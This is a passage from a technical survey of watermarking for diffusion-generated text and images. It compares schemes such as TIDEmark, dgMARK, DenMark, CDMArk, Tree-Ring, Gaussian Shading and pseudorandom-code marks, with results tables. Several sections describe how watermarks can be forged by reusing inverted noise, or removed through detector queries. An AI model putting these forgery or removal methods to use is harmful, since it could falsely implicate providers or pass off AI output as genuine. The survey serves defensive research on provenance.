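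Luxembourg and colleagues prove that, averaged over the states, each position keeps its saved probabilities, which are the probabilities after the software has applied a temperature and discarded all but the top 20 candidates. The proof does not show that the words still fit together. Suppose the model wrote "New" and therefore gave "York" nearly all the probability at the next position. If the redraw changes "New" to "Los", "York" still has nearly all the saved probability.

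In a control experiment on code completion with LLaDA, redrawing each token from its saved probabilities without a watermark lowered the similarity score from 58.0 to 55.0. TIDEmark scored 55.3, so the loss came from the redrawing, not the mark.

TIDEmark can also mark tokens while the model is writing, which lets later passes adapt to them. Luxembourg and colleagues do not claim the guarantee for this version. Tokens already in the block carry information about its state, so the model's later predictions also depend on that state. The same reasoning applies to Gumbel numbers that stay fixed across passes.

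The guarantee also does not cover tilting, an optional step that gives extra weight to high-scoring blocks after the transport problem is solved. The table compares TIDEmark, applied to finished blocks linked in a chain, with a position-keyed Gumbel watermark applied during writing. Each cell gives the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, followed by the quality score.

| Model | Task | Unmarked quality | Gumbel | TIDEmark | TIDEmark with tilting |
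|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | news summaries | 26.9 | 63.5% / 26.2 | 51.5% / 26.4 | 83.0% / 26.3 |
| LLaDA | financial questions | 17.4 | 97.0% / 15.0 | 34.0% / 16.9 | 76.5% / 17.0 |
| LLaDA | code completion | 58.0 | 12.0% / 56.6 | 17.0% / 55.3 | 52.1% / 51.9 |
| LLaDA | Python problems | 35.4 | 37.2% / 24.4 | 2.4% / 26.8 | 14.0% / 22.0 |
| LLaDA 2.1 | news summaries | 24.7 | 13.5% / 24.8 | 19.5% / 24.6 | 97.5% / 24.4 |
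| LLaDA 2.1 | financial questions | 20.4 | 15.5% / 20.5 | 30.0% / 20.2 | 97.5% / 20.1 |
| LLaDA 2.1 | code completion | 40.5 | 2.1% / 42.3 | 13.8% / 39.7 | 86.2% / 37.3 |
| LLaDA 2.1 | Python problems | 84.2 | 5.5% / 79.9 | 4.3% / 79.3 | 67.7% / 34.8 |

The quality score measures overlap with reference texts for summaries and financial answers, similarity to the correct code for code completions, and the percentage of problems solved for Python tasks.

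With a chain layout and no tilting, TIDEmark detected at most about half of the marked texts. It did better than the Gumbel watermark on three of the four tasks with LLaDA 2.1 and worse on three of the four with the original LLaDA, though the temperatures were not always the same for both methods. Another layout, which links every position to the middle one, did far better on LLaDA 2.1's prose under the same guarantee. It detected 99.0% of news summaries and 99.5% of financial answers, but lowered their quality scores to 23.7 and 19.4 and raised the perplexity of the summaries from 4.1 to 16.5. The paper's headline rates, up to 99% for news summaries and 93% for code completion, come from the tilted version at a looser false-positive rate of 5%.

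By these measures, tilting barely reduced the quality of summaries and financial answers. It did much more damage to programs, where one wrong token can break the result. On LLaDA 2.1, tilting raised detection on the Python problems from 4.3% to 67.7% but lowered the share of problems the model solved from 79.3% to 34.8%.

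## Can the order of writing, the meaning or a message carry the mark?

The order of writing and the meaning of the text can carry a mark, and a mark can carry a message. dgMARK steers which blank the model fills next without changing the word probabilities. DenMark compares several ways of continuing a half-written passage and keeps the one whose meaning best fits a secret key. CDMArk writes a number, such as an account number, into the text, whereas the schemes above only let a detector check whether a mark is present.

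### Choosing which blank to fill

dgMARK, published by Hong and No in January 2026, uses a key to label half of the vocabulary 0 and the other half 1. A token matches its position if it has label 1 at an odd position or label 0 at an even one. At each step, the model proposes a token for every blank. An ordinary confidence-based sampler fills the blank whose proposed token is most probable. dgMARK does the same but considers only blanks whose proposed tokens match, unless none do.

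Suppose the model has written "The □ □ □ the □" and makes these proposals:

| Position | Proposal | Probability | Label | Label needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ferry | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | before | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | rain | 35% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary sampler would write "left". dgMARK writes "before", the more probable of the two matching proposals, and leaves position 3 for later. With "before" in place, the model predicts position 3 again and may now propose "sailed", which has label 1 and matches.

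Arabi and colleagues point out that the finished text does not reveal the unmasking order. The detector doesn't need the order because it only counts matches. Matches become more common because the software keeps a matching word once it has written it, but delays writing a non-matching word, which may change in the meantime.

Random sampling strengthens the effect. Suppose a position is equally likely to get "ferry" or "boat", only "ferry" matches, and the software waits whenever it draws "boat". If it gets two draws, "ferry" ends up in the text with probability

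1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and with three draws the figure is 0.875. So dgMARK is not distortion-free, even though it never edits a probability, and Hong and No do not claim that it is.

They warn that a perfectly trained model would give the same results in any order, leaving no signal. This seems too pessimistic when the software samples at random, because the calculation above holds however well the model was trained, as long as the software can draw again.

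### Detection, lookahead and sliding windows

Half the tokens would match by chance, so the detector uses the green-list z-score with γ = 0.5. For example, 140 matches in 200 tokens give a z of 5.7. In the samples Hong and No print, 68% to 78% of tokens match in marked text and 43% to 57% in unmarked text.

Always filling the most probable matching blank can leave fewer matching proposals for later blanks. The lookahead variant tries each of the top few matching blanks, usually three. For each one, it fills the blank temporarily, runs the model again and counts how many of the remaining blanks would have matching proposals. It then keeps the choice with the highest count. This made generation 2.7 times slower than without a watermark, compared with 1.16 times for the basic version.

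These results are for LLaDA 1.5 on C4 prompts. Hong and No kept only answers longer than 200 tokens.

| Sampling | Watermark | Perplexity | TPR at 1% FPR | Detected at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | none | 4.03 | – | – |
| greedy | dgMARK | 4.44 | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| greedy | dgMARK with lookahead | 4.75 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| random | none | 4.21 | – | – |
| random | dgMARK | 5.27 | 100% | 92.9% |
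| random | dgMARK with lookahead | 5.40 | 100% | 100% |

With random sampling and no lookahead, the z = 4 threshold caught about 96% of C4 texts from both the original LLaDA and Dream. On short-story prompts, it caught 98% of texts from LLaDA but only 68% from Dream. Length may explain part of that gap, since Hong and No accepted Dream texts of just over 100 tokens.

Using four labels instead of two also strengthens the mark, since only a quarter of the vocabulary then matches each position, and it needs no extra model runs. With greedy decoding, this raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 92.0% to 98.6%, at a perplexity of 4.84.

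dgMARK needs several blanks to choose from, so small blocks weaken it. With greedy decoding, detection at 1% FPR fell from 92% with blocks of 32 to 74% with blocks of 8. The main version also fills only one blank per step, which gives up the speed of diffusion. Hong and No tested a faster version that fills every matching blank whose proposal has a probability above 90%. It detected 88% of texts, with almost no change in perplexity.

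Inserting or deleting a token shifts everything after it by one position, which turns matches into mismatches. If 70% of tokens matched before, about 30% of those after the change will match. A single insertion in the middle of a text could therefore bring the overall score back to zero. Hong and No's second detector computes z for every run of eight tokens, squares the results and averages them. Squaring makes an unusually low number of matches count as much as an unusually high one. The average should be about 1 for unmarked text and about 2.1 at a match rate of either 70% or 30%.

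The tests labeled each token by whether its ID number in the vocabulary was odd or even, which is insecure because anyone can look up the ID. Hong and No say a keyed function could replace this rule, and they suggest changing the function about every 16 tokens to make it harder to infer. They give no formal guarantee against forgery.

### What dgMARK costs in quality

Hong and No ran three benchmarks with greedy decoding and compared dgMARK with a green list on the same models writing from left to right. They set the green list's δ to 3 to match the detection rate of dgMARK with lookahead.

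| Model | Test | No watermark | dgMARK | With lookahead | Green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | general knowledge | 64.8% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.8% |
| LLaDA | school mathematics | 79.7% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| LLaDA | Python problems | 42.7% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 9.2% |
| Dream | general knowledge | 70.0% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 55.8% |
| Dream | school mathematics | 80.0% | 74.6% | 70.1% | 66.1% |
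| Dream | Python problems | 42.7% | 47.0% | 34.2% | 28.7% |

The general-knowledge answers were only three tokens long, which left hardly any order to steer, so those scores are less impressive. LLaDA lost a third of its Python score, a serious drop but much smaller than the drop with the green list.

Hong and No also compared dgMARK with the averaging scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues on LLaDA 1.5. Detection rates were close, at 92.9% for dgMARK with random sampling and 91.7% for averaging at δ = 2, but dgMARK had lower perplexity (5.27 versus 6.04). Some of that gap may come from the order of writing. Hong and No used the sampling settings from the original work on averaging, whose main tests generated text in random order, which raises perplexity on its own.

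Arabi and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran the public dgMARK code on their own prompts without lookahead. Even at its best-detecting setting, it caught fewer unedited texts than TANGO and raised perplexity more. The missing lookahead would have lowered detection, as would the length of their texts, which had 128 tokens while Hong and No's had more than 200. A match rate of 65% gives a z of 3.4 at 128 tokens but 4.2 at 200. *DenMark* reports tests with lookahead and texts of at least 150 tokens, in which dgMARK detected between 98% and 100% of unedited texts from LLaDA at 1% FPR. It appears to be a strong watermark for long answers if the provider can run the model the extra times that lookahead requires.

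### Scoring the meaning of unfinished text

Every watermark described so far depends on which particular tokens appear, so rewriting a text in other words can erase it. Semantic watermarks put the signal in the meaning instead. With an autoregressive model, the software can write a whole sentence, check its meaning against the key and try again until one fits. A diffusion model may work on many sentences at once, leaving no finished sentence to check until late in the process.

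DenMark, from September 2026, avoids this problem by guessing the unwritten parts of each passage. It divides the answer into units with a fixed number of tokens. At each step it prepares several candidates for a unit, each of which fills one or more of the unit's blanks with sampled tokens. The model then fills each candidate's remaining blanks in a single pass. These temporary completions, called rollouts, let the software score a unit's meaning before the unit is complete. It averages the scores of each candidate's rollouts, keeps the tokens of the best candidate and discards the rollouts.

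The score comes from an encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each unit, the key supplies a set of directions in that space and a plus or minus sign for each direction. The score is the average of

sign × (encoded meaning · direction)

Suppose the encoding has two numbers instead of hundreds, and the key is set so that a high first number and a low second one raise the score. A candidate whose completed unit encodes as (0.6, 0.8) scores (0.6 − 0.8)/2 = −0.1. Another at (0.8, −0.6) scores (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, so it is selected.

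Using 16 candidates with two or three rollouts each gives most of the benefit, so the encoder may have to score 48 completed units in one step. The table gives the average generation time on one GH200 processor.

| Watermark | Seconds per token |
|---|---|
| none | 0.054 |
| UMR | 0.070 |
| PatternMark | 0.089 |
| averaging scheme | 0.118 |
| dgMARK with lookahead | 0.236 |
| DenMark | 0.642 |

At these speeds, a 300-token answer takes 16 seconds without a watermark and more than three minutes with DenMark. A provider that chose a diffusion model for its speed would probably not accept that delay for ordinary traffic.

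The detector needs the key and the encoder but not the diffusion model. It cuts the text into units, scores each one and takes the average. Because edits move the boundaries between units, it repeats this with several unit sizes and compares each result with the scores of 10,000 unmarked texts of similar length to get a p-value. Trying more sizes makes a low p-value more likely by chance, so the detector multiplies the smallest one by the number of sizes. With five sizes and a smallest p-value of 0.001, the final value would be 0.005.

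DenMark detected between 96% and 100% of unedited LLaDA texts at a 1% false positive rate, no better than dgMARK or PatternMark. Its advantage was on paraphrased and rewritten texts, where it detected far more than either method.

### Writing a number into the text

A payload is a message inside the watermark. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 model versions, and twenty are enough for about a million accounts. Without a payload, detection can establish only that a text came from a model run with a particular key.

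Most earlier payload schemes give each bit its own share of the text. *DERMARK* (2025) assigns each bit a separate segment and writes it there with a green-list watermark. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) uses a hash of the preceding tokens to decide which part of the message each token carries. In a diffusion model, those preceding tokens may still be masked when the token is generated.

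Huang and Wan (2026), in *From TDMA to CDMA*, compare such schemes to time-division radio, in which callers take turns on one frequency. Their scheme, CDMArk, is modeled on code division instead. *TATTOOED* (2022), a paper on watermarking neural networks, explains that phones in a code-division system transmit at the same time on the same frequency. Each phone uses its own sequence of pluses and minuses, and the base station recovers that phone's bits by comparing the combined signal with the sequence. CDMArk likewise spreads the whole message over all the tokens.

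A simplified version with two bits shows how this can work. The key assigns each token a plus or minus label and gives each bit a code of these labels that repeats every four positions. The software aims for the labels in a bit's code to send a 1 and for the opposite labels to send a 0. Suppose bit A is 1 and bit B is 0.

| Position | Code A | Code B | A = 1 calls for | B = 0 calls for | Software favours |
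|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | neither |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | − |
| 4 | − | − | − | + | neither |

The detector adds 1 for each token whose label agrees with code A and subtracts 1 for each token whose label doesn't, then does the same for code B. If the software always got the label it favoured, a 200-token text would total about +100 for A and −100 for B, give or take 10 for the positions left to chance, and the plus and minus signs would give the message 1, 0.

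Suppose half of the text is a quotation that the model has to copy exactly. If each bit were stored in its own half, one bit would be lost. With codes, each total shrinks to about 50, but both bits remain readable.

Huang and Wan report that CDMArk has a better trade-off between imperceptibility and effectiveness than earlier schemes. A theorem in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) supports the general approach. It shows that any scheme that assigns bits to separate positions can be replaced by one in which every bit influences every position where the model has a choice, with no loss of detection power or text quality. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

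### How many bits a text can hold

A longer payload needs more text, because the bits split the same evidence. If a text is long enough for a plain watermark to reach a z of 10, dividing the evidence evenly among 16 bits leaves each with an average z of 10/√16, or 2.5. The detector would then get about 0.6% of bits wrong and recover the whole message about 90% of the time. With 32 bits, the error rate per bit rises to about 4%, and the chance of recovering the whole message falls to about 29%.

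Accuracy per bit is easy to misread, because a detector can get most bits right and still rarely recover the whole message. In a preliminary test on an autoregressive model, *Advancing Beyond Identification* reports 90.1% bit accuracy for a 24-bit message and 87.1% for 32 bits. If the errors were independent, the detector would get all 24 bits right only 8% of the time.

Diffusion may help here because the software has the probabilities for a whole block before it writes any of it. Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, calculate how many bits this allows in a simple case. Suppose every position offers exactly two equally likely tokens, and the software splits the vocabulary into two halves to represent 0 and 1. The two tokens fall in different halves at about half the positions, and only those positions can carry a bit. The detector cannot identify them,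 but the software can, and it can choose an encoding that works around the others. This allows 0.5 bits per token, or 100 bits in 200 tokens, while keeping the output distribution almost unchanged.

In a simulation on LLaDA, Guo and colleagues reached 0.375 bits per token with fewer than 10% of bits wrong. But they used only two blocks of eight tokens, at temperatures of 2 or higher, and considered only the 20 most probable sequences for each block. Their detector also needs the sequences the model might have written and the probability of each. The computation grows exponentially with length, so the result is far from a working system.

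### What a payload requires of the provider

To put an account number in the text, the provider has to set the payload separately for every request. It also has to keep a record linking each number to a customer for as long as it wants to trace old texts. That record is personal data, and anyone who obtained both it and the key could identify customers who had published texts anonymously.

Errors also matter more than in plain detection. If a provider with a million customers used every 20-bit number, a single wrong bit would point to another real customer. With 30 bits, only about one number in a thousand would belong to a customer, so the provider could usually recognise an error, but the text would have to be 50% longer. The provider could instead give each customer a separate key and test each text against every key. With a million keys, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% would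 require a rate of one in a hundred million for each key.

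## How are diffusion-generated images watermarked?

Several leading watermarks for diffusion-generated images hide a pattern in the random noise from which the model starts. The detector runs the model backwards to estimate that noise and then looks for the pattern. The best of these methods detect nearly every marked image after ordinary edits, at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Their main weakness is that anyone with a similar model can also recover the noise and reuse it to forge the watermark. These methods may not work for masked diffusion models for text, which start from blanks rather than random noise.

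### From noise to image

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models that work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent is a 4 × 64 × 64 grid of 16,384 numbers.

To make an image, the software draws 16,384 values of initial noise from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network guided by the prompt removes the noise over about 50 steps, and a second network, the decoder, turns the denoised values, called the latent, into pixels. A provider can place a watermark in the initial noise or in the decoder.

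### A mark in the decoder's weights

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) built the watermark into the decoder. They first trained an extractor, a network that reads a 48-bit message from an image even after cropping or compression. They then adjusted the decoder's weights until the extractor read the same chosen message from every image the decoder produced, penalizing visible changes. This adjustment took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 training images.

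The detector needs only the extractor and the message, not the image model or the prompt. An unmarked image should match each bit half the time, so at least 41 of the 48 bits would match by chance about three times in ten million. This assumes the bits are independent, and Fernandez and colleagues had to adjust the extractor to make them so. They do not prove that the images keep their original distribution.

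At a theoretical false-positive rate of one in a billion, the detector caught 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images that were cropped, brightened and compressed. A provider can also give each customer a copy of the model with a unique message. Among 100,000 customers, the extractor identified the right one for 98% of unedited images and 40% of images with all three edits.

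This design suits a provider that releases its model's weights. The original Stable Diffusion software watermarked each finished image, and a user could switch this off by disabling one line of code. Stable Signature has no such line because the decoder itself produces the mark. When Fernandez and colleagues tried to erase the mark by training the decoder further, the images deteriorated before the mark had weakened much. But someone who obtained the extractor could erase or forge the mark, and someone with the provider's original, unmarked autoencoder (the decoder and its matching encoder) could erase it with little visible damage. Two customers could also average their models' weights, which preserved only the bits their messages shared.

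### Running the model backwards

A watermark in the initial noise is useful only if the detector can recover that noise from the finished image. This is possible with samplers such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which make no random choices after the initial noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image.

At each step, every value in the latent is a weighted sum of a clean value and some noise, and the squares of the two weights add up to 1. Suppose a value is 1.20, the weights are 0.8 for the clean part and 0.6 for the noise, and the network predicts that the noise is 0.50. The clean value is then

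(1.20 − 0.6 × 0.50) / 0.8 = 1.125

If the next step has weights of 0.96 and 0.28, the software mixes the two parts again and gets 0.96 × 1.125 + 0.28 × 0.50 = 1.22.

The detector would need the prediction of 0.50 to go back from 1.22 to 1.20, but the network made that prediction from the noisier latent, which the detector doesn't have. The detector instead uses the network's prediction for the current latent. If that is 0.45, the same arithmetic in reverse gives 1.18. Real steps are much smaller than this one, but the errors add up over 50 of them. The detector also doesn't have the prompt, so it runs the inversion with an empty one. Compressing or resizing the image adds more error.

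The recovered noise still resembles the initial noise. *Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Noise recovered with the provider's model almost always scored above 0.5, and the average score for unrelated noise was 9.4 standard deviations below 0.5. The initial noise can therefore serve as the watermark without any added pattern, if the key-holder can regenerate every noise grid the model has used and search through them.

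Inversion is slow. In the tests reported in *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), checking an image took about 19 seconds, while generating one took 3.

### Rings in the noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first watermark of this kind. The method places a pattern in the initial noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise grid as a sum of waves. The software writes concentric rings around the centre of the transform, where the longest waves are represented. Every point on a ring has the same value, drawn at random from a bell curve. The software then converts the transform back into noise and generates the image as usual.

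Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves a ring unchanged. Wen and colleagues found that this also holds through the diffusion process, so the rings in the recovered noise survive when someone rotates the finished image. After a rotation of 75 degrees, detection had an AUROC of 0.935 with the ring pattern and 0.486, about the same as guessing, with a random pattern without rings.

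The detector needs the model and the ring values. It measures how far the recovered transform is from those values and calculates how often unmarked images would come that close. This calculation assumes that the noise recovered from an ordinary photograph follows a bell curve, which Wen and colleagues found to be a good approximation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified every unedited watermarked image from Stable Diffusion. It detected an average of 69% across unedited images and six kinds of edit, compared with 45% for the best of three older methods.

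Adding rings to the noise changes its distribution, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that the output distribution stays the same. According to *Hidden in the Noise*, an attacker can exploit this shift by comparing many marked images with unmarked ones to learn enough about the pattern to remove or forge it.

### Bits that choose half of the bell curve

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, found a way to store a message while keeping the bell curve intact. In the main version, each value of the initial noise carries one bit, b. The software draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the value to

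z = Φ⁻¹((u + b) / 2)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve with that share of the probability to its left. A 0 always gives a value from the left half of the curve, and a 1 gives a value from the right half.

Suppose u is 0.4. If the bit is 1, then (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and z is about 0.52. If the bit is 0, then 0.4/2 = 0.2, and z is about −0.84. The detector only has to check the sign of z to read the bit. If inversion turns 0.52 into 0.31, the detector still reads a 1, but if inversion turns it into −0.05, the detector wrongly reads a 0.

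The software repeats the 256-bit message 64 times to fill all 16,384 values, then scrambles the copies with a stream cipher so that the bits look random. Each scrambled bit sets the sign of one value. About half the values are therefore positive and half negative, in random order, and together they look like ordinary noise. The detector unscrambles the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if 30% of the signs were wrong at random, the vote on any given bit would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

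Yang and colleagues prove that any efficient test that distinguishes marked images from unmarked ones could also distinguish the cipher's output from random bits, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The detector needs the model and the cipher key. To trace an image to its user, the provider also needs a list of the messages assigned to customers.

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector identified all unedited watermarked images and more than 99% of edited ones, averaged over nine kinds of edit. In the same test, Tree-Ring identified about 90% of edited images and Stable Signature about 50%. Longer messages are harder to recover because they leave fewer copies of each bit. After edits, the detector read 97% of bits correctly in 256-bit messages, 88% in 1,024-bit messages and 73% in 4,096-bit messages.

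At 97% accuracy per bit, a decoder can find the closest match in a list of customers, but it can't reliably read a licence or a date from the message itself. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Gaussian Shannon*, found that some errors cluster in one part of the latent and others scatter over all of it. They combine majority voting, which can correct the clustered errors, with an error-correcting code for the scattered ones.

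### One key for many images

The proof for Gaussian Shading covers a single image, or many images if each has its own cipher key. If the provider reuses a key with the same message, every image starts from the same pattern of signs. Gunn, Zhao and Song tested this case in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) and found that images from one prompt became visibly alike. In one set showing a rose in ice, the flower was always in the same place. The average score on a measure of visual difference between images fell from 0.757 to 0.650. Yang and colleagues had found no loss of quality, but Gunn and colleagues inferred from the published code that Yang's team had used a new key for every image.

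If every image uses a new key, the detector has to try many keys, as it does for text. Yang and colleagues list key management among their method's limitations. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, uses one fixed key. According to Wang and colleagues, half of the latent carries a short code that the detector uses to unscramble the other half.

### Signs that look random

That short code comes from Gunn and colleagues' scheme, which sets the signs of the initial noise values with a pseudorandom code. The code produces a different string of signs for every image. Without the key, these strings look like coin tosses, even to someone who has many of them. The sizes of the values are drawn at random as usual.

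The key contains thousands of rules, each linking three positions in the latent. In a marked image, the signs at those three positions usually multiply to a value that the key specifies. The code flips a few signs in each image to break about 5% of the rules, which helps to hide the rules. Unmarked noise satisfies each rule half the time.

Suppose inversion gets 20% of the signs wrong. With the settings that Gunn and colleagues used for a 512-bit message, a marked image would still satisfy about 60% of the roughly 15,800 rules. That is about 1,500 more than expected by chance, a difference of over 20 standard deviations. The real detector does better by giving more weight to large values, whose signs inversion is less likely to change.

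Gunn and colleagues prove two theorems:

- No efficient algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after requesting many images, as long as the underlying code is pseudorandom. Image quality therefore cannot fall by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently.
- For any image made without the key, the chance that a randomly generated key flags it is no higher than a limit the provider chooses.

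The experiments are consistent with the first theorem. Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unwatermarked images. It did no better than guessing on new images, though it learned to recognise every other watermark they tested. They also measured FID, which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a reference set. On one set of prompts, FID was 63.7 with the watermark and 63.5 without, but between 68.7 and 70.1 with Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature.

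The detector needs the key and a model for the inversion, but not the prompt. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified every unedited watermarked image and 94% of those compressed enough to look blurry. The 512-bit message was almost as robust as detection, and an unedited image could hold about 2,500 bits.

The proof of undetectability does not fully cover the version Gunn and colleagues tested, because its settings fall outside the range the proof requires. They advise against using it where undetectability is critical. Wang and colleagues report that cryptanalysts have since found concrete weaknesses in this code at practical settings.

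### Reusing the noise from a marked image

An undetectable watermark can still be easy to forge. Inversion requires no secret, so a forger can use a public model to recover the noise from one marked image. Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that the forger can then generate a new image from that noise, or alter a real photograph slightly so that inverting it gives the same noise. The detector finds a valid watermark in either image. A forger could use this to get a provider blamed for an image it did not generate, or to make a genuine news photograph look like AI output.

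Yang and colleagues had warned in 2024 that someone with the provider's model could frame an innocent customer this way. In tests by Gunn and colleagues, their watermark resisted forgeries made by learning the pattern from many images, but reusing noise does not involve learning the pattern.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the detector for the pseudorandom-code watermark accepted 96% of the new images that the forger generated from reused noise with the provider's own model, and 75% when the forger used an older version of Stable Diffusion. The error correction that lets the watermark survive compression also corrects for errors in the noise that the forger recovers by inversion.

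A stricter comparison of the recovered noise with the original helps detect forgeries only in some cases. *Hidden in the Noise* reported that forgeries made with a different model fell well below its similarity threshold. Wang and colleagues tried a similar check on the pseudorandom-code watermark. The check accepted 13% of new images made with the older model but 73% of those made with the provider's own model. It also misclassified 97% of blurred genuine images as forged.

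### Tying the noise to the picture

*Reject and Report*, published in November 2026, presents a defence that uses the initial noise to record what the generated picture shows. It builds on watermarks that use only the signs of the noise values, which leaves their magnitudes free to carry a second message.

The software first generates a draft image. A network reduces the draft's content to 128 bits, so that only images from the same prompt get similar bits. An error-correcting code spreads these bits over all 16,384 values, and a secret string of random bits scrambles them.

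Each scrambled bit then determines the size of one value. If the bit is 0, the software keeps the original size. If it is 1, the software replaces that size with the one at the mirror-image percentile. For example, 0.25, at the 20th percentile, becomes 1.28, at the 80th. Mirroring a random percentile gives another random percentile, so the sizes keep their usual distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that the defence is undetectable if the watermark in the signs is also undetectable. The software generates the final image from these values, with the same prompt and signs as the draft.

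A forged image carries the noise of the image it was made from, including a description of the original's content. The detector extracts this description and compares it with the image being checked. If they don't match, it reports a forgery and can identify which original the forger used. An earlier defence, SemBind, also ties the watermark to the content, but the forgeries it rejects look like unmarked images, so the provider never learns of the attempt.

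The table gives results for forgeries made with the provider's own model, starting from images of everyday scenes.

| Watermark | Forgery | Accepted, no defence | Accepted, SemBind | Accepted, new defence | Reported as forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pseudorandom code | new image | 95.6% | 16.9% | 1.4% | 94.3% |
| pseudorandom code | real photograph | 99.0% | 17.0% | 0% | 100% |
| *Gaussian Shading++* | new image | 96.9% | 46.2% | 1.8% | 93.9% |
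| *Gaussian Shading++* | real photograph | 100% | 55.0% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure for photographs comes from only 100 forgeries. On a second set of prompts, less like the network's training prompts, the new defence accepted 10% to 13% of new images. It accepted at least 99% of genuine images when they were unedited and at least 85% after each of seven kinds of processing. It wrongly reported no more than 1% of genuine images as forged.

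The defence doubles the time needed to generate an image. Its description of the content can distinguish a dog from a cat but is too coarse to distinguish one dog from another, so a forger could still replace one person in a scene with another. The network that describes the content also has to stay secret. When the forger had a copy of it, the detector accepted up to 83% of forgeries. An extra check stopped these forgeries, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against a forger who knew about it.

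### Proofs against removal

A watermark that is provably undetectable without the key can also be easier to remove than the proof might suggest, because the design is public and anyone who gets an image from the provider already knows it is marked. The detector uses the signs of the latent's values, so an attacker can target those signs and damage the watermark more than random noise of the same size would. An earlier defence hid the signs by applying a secret rotation to the whole latent, with a proof that no efficient attacker could then do better than random noise.

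That proof assumes that the attacker cannot use the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) points out that Google already lets the public query its SynthID watermark detector. It shows that an attacker who submits a large enough batch of queries can work out the secret rotation. Full recovery would take on the order of 16,384², or about 270 million, queries, which Lee and Chang consider impractical, but their attack did much better than guessing.

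Lee and Chang's scheme, from October 2026, adds a new rotation of half the latent for every image, so an attacker who studies one image learns almost nothing about the next. They prove that an attacker who makes a change of a given size has at most a negligible advantage over someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker might put the whole change into one half of the latent, where it is as strong as noise √2 times as large spread over both halves.

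The theorem compares attackers with random noise, so experiments are still needed to determine how much change the mark survives. It also measures the change in the latent, where an edit that looks minor to a viewer may be large. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses all detector queries in advance, so Lee and Chang's main result does not cover attackers who adapt each query to the previous answer.

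## Do the image methods carry over to text?

The image methods carry over to text only in part. A masked diffusion model has no initial noise, so there is nowhere to put a Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading mark. But it draws tokens at random, and a key can control those draws much as it controls an image model's noise. Continuous diffusion language models start from Gaussian noise, but there seems to be no published test of a watermark in that noise.

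### Why text offers fewer places for a mark

Gloaguen and colleagues call image watermarks "fundamentally inapplicable" to diffusion language models because those watermarks work in a continuous space and tokens are discrete. They are right about watermarks hidden in the initial noise, at least for masked models. An image model draws 16,384 random values before its first step, but a masked model starts every answer of a given length from the same row of masks, so it has no initial randomness in which to hide a watermark.

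DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, and a provider could use a key to choose them. But little trace of that choice would remain in the finished text, because the first pass replaces every starting token. A noise value in an image method can also change slightly and keep its sign, while any change to a token produces a different token.

Text can also hold far fewer watermark bits than an image. Gunn and colleagues could store about 2,500 bits in an unedited image. If a language model has two bits of uncertainty per token, the same as a choice among four equally likely tokens, a 200-token answer has 400 bits in total. A watermark that preserves the output distribution cannot carry more than that.

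Edits are another difficulty, because one inserted word moves every later token out of line with a key that depends on position.

These problems come from discrete tokens rather than from language itself. Some image models, such as Paella, also generate discrete tokens, and continuous language models don't use them until the last step.

| | Continuous image model | Masked text model | Continuous text model |
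|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Gaussian noise | identical masks | Gaussian noise |
| Later random choices | none with DDIM | one or more draws per token | none with a deterministic sampler |
| How a detector checks the randomness | inversion | looks up keyed numbers for each token | inversion from embeddings, untested |
| Mark in the weights | Stable Signature | GaussMark | no known test |

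### Keying the draws instead of the noise

A masked model makes its random choices as it fills each position, so the position-keyed Gumbel watermark is the closest counterpart to keyed initial noise. Its detector can look up the keyed numbers without running the model backwards.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, the long-key baseline that Gloaguen and colleagues tested on LLaDA, uses the same idea. It also shifts the key by a random amount for each request, so the same prompt can get different answers. The detector allows for inserted and deleted tokens when it aligns the text with the key.

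Both watermarks need randomness they can control, and researchers disagree about how much the models normally use. Gloaguen and colleagues write that LLaDA and Dream work best at a temperature of 0.5. Raban and colleagues, who say they follow the developers' recommendations, use random sampling for Dream but greedy decoding for LLaDA. With greedy, confidence-based decoding, LLaDA makes no random draws for a key to control, so any watermark has to change what the model would have written.

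### Running a masked model backwards

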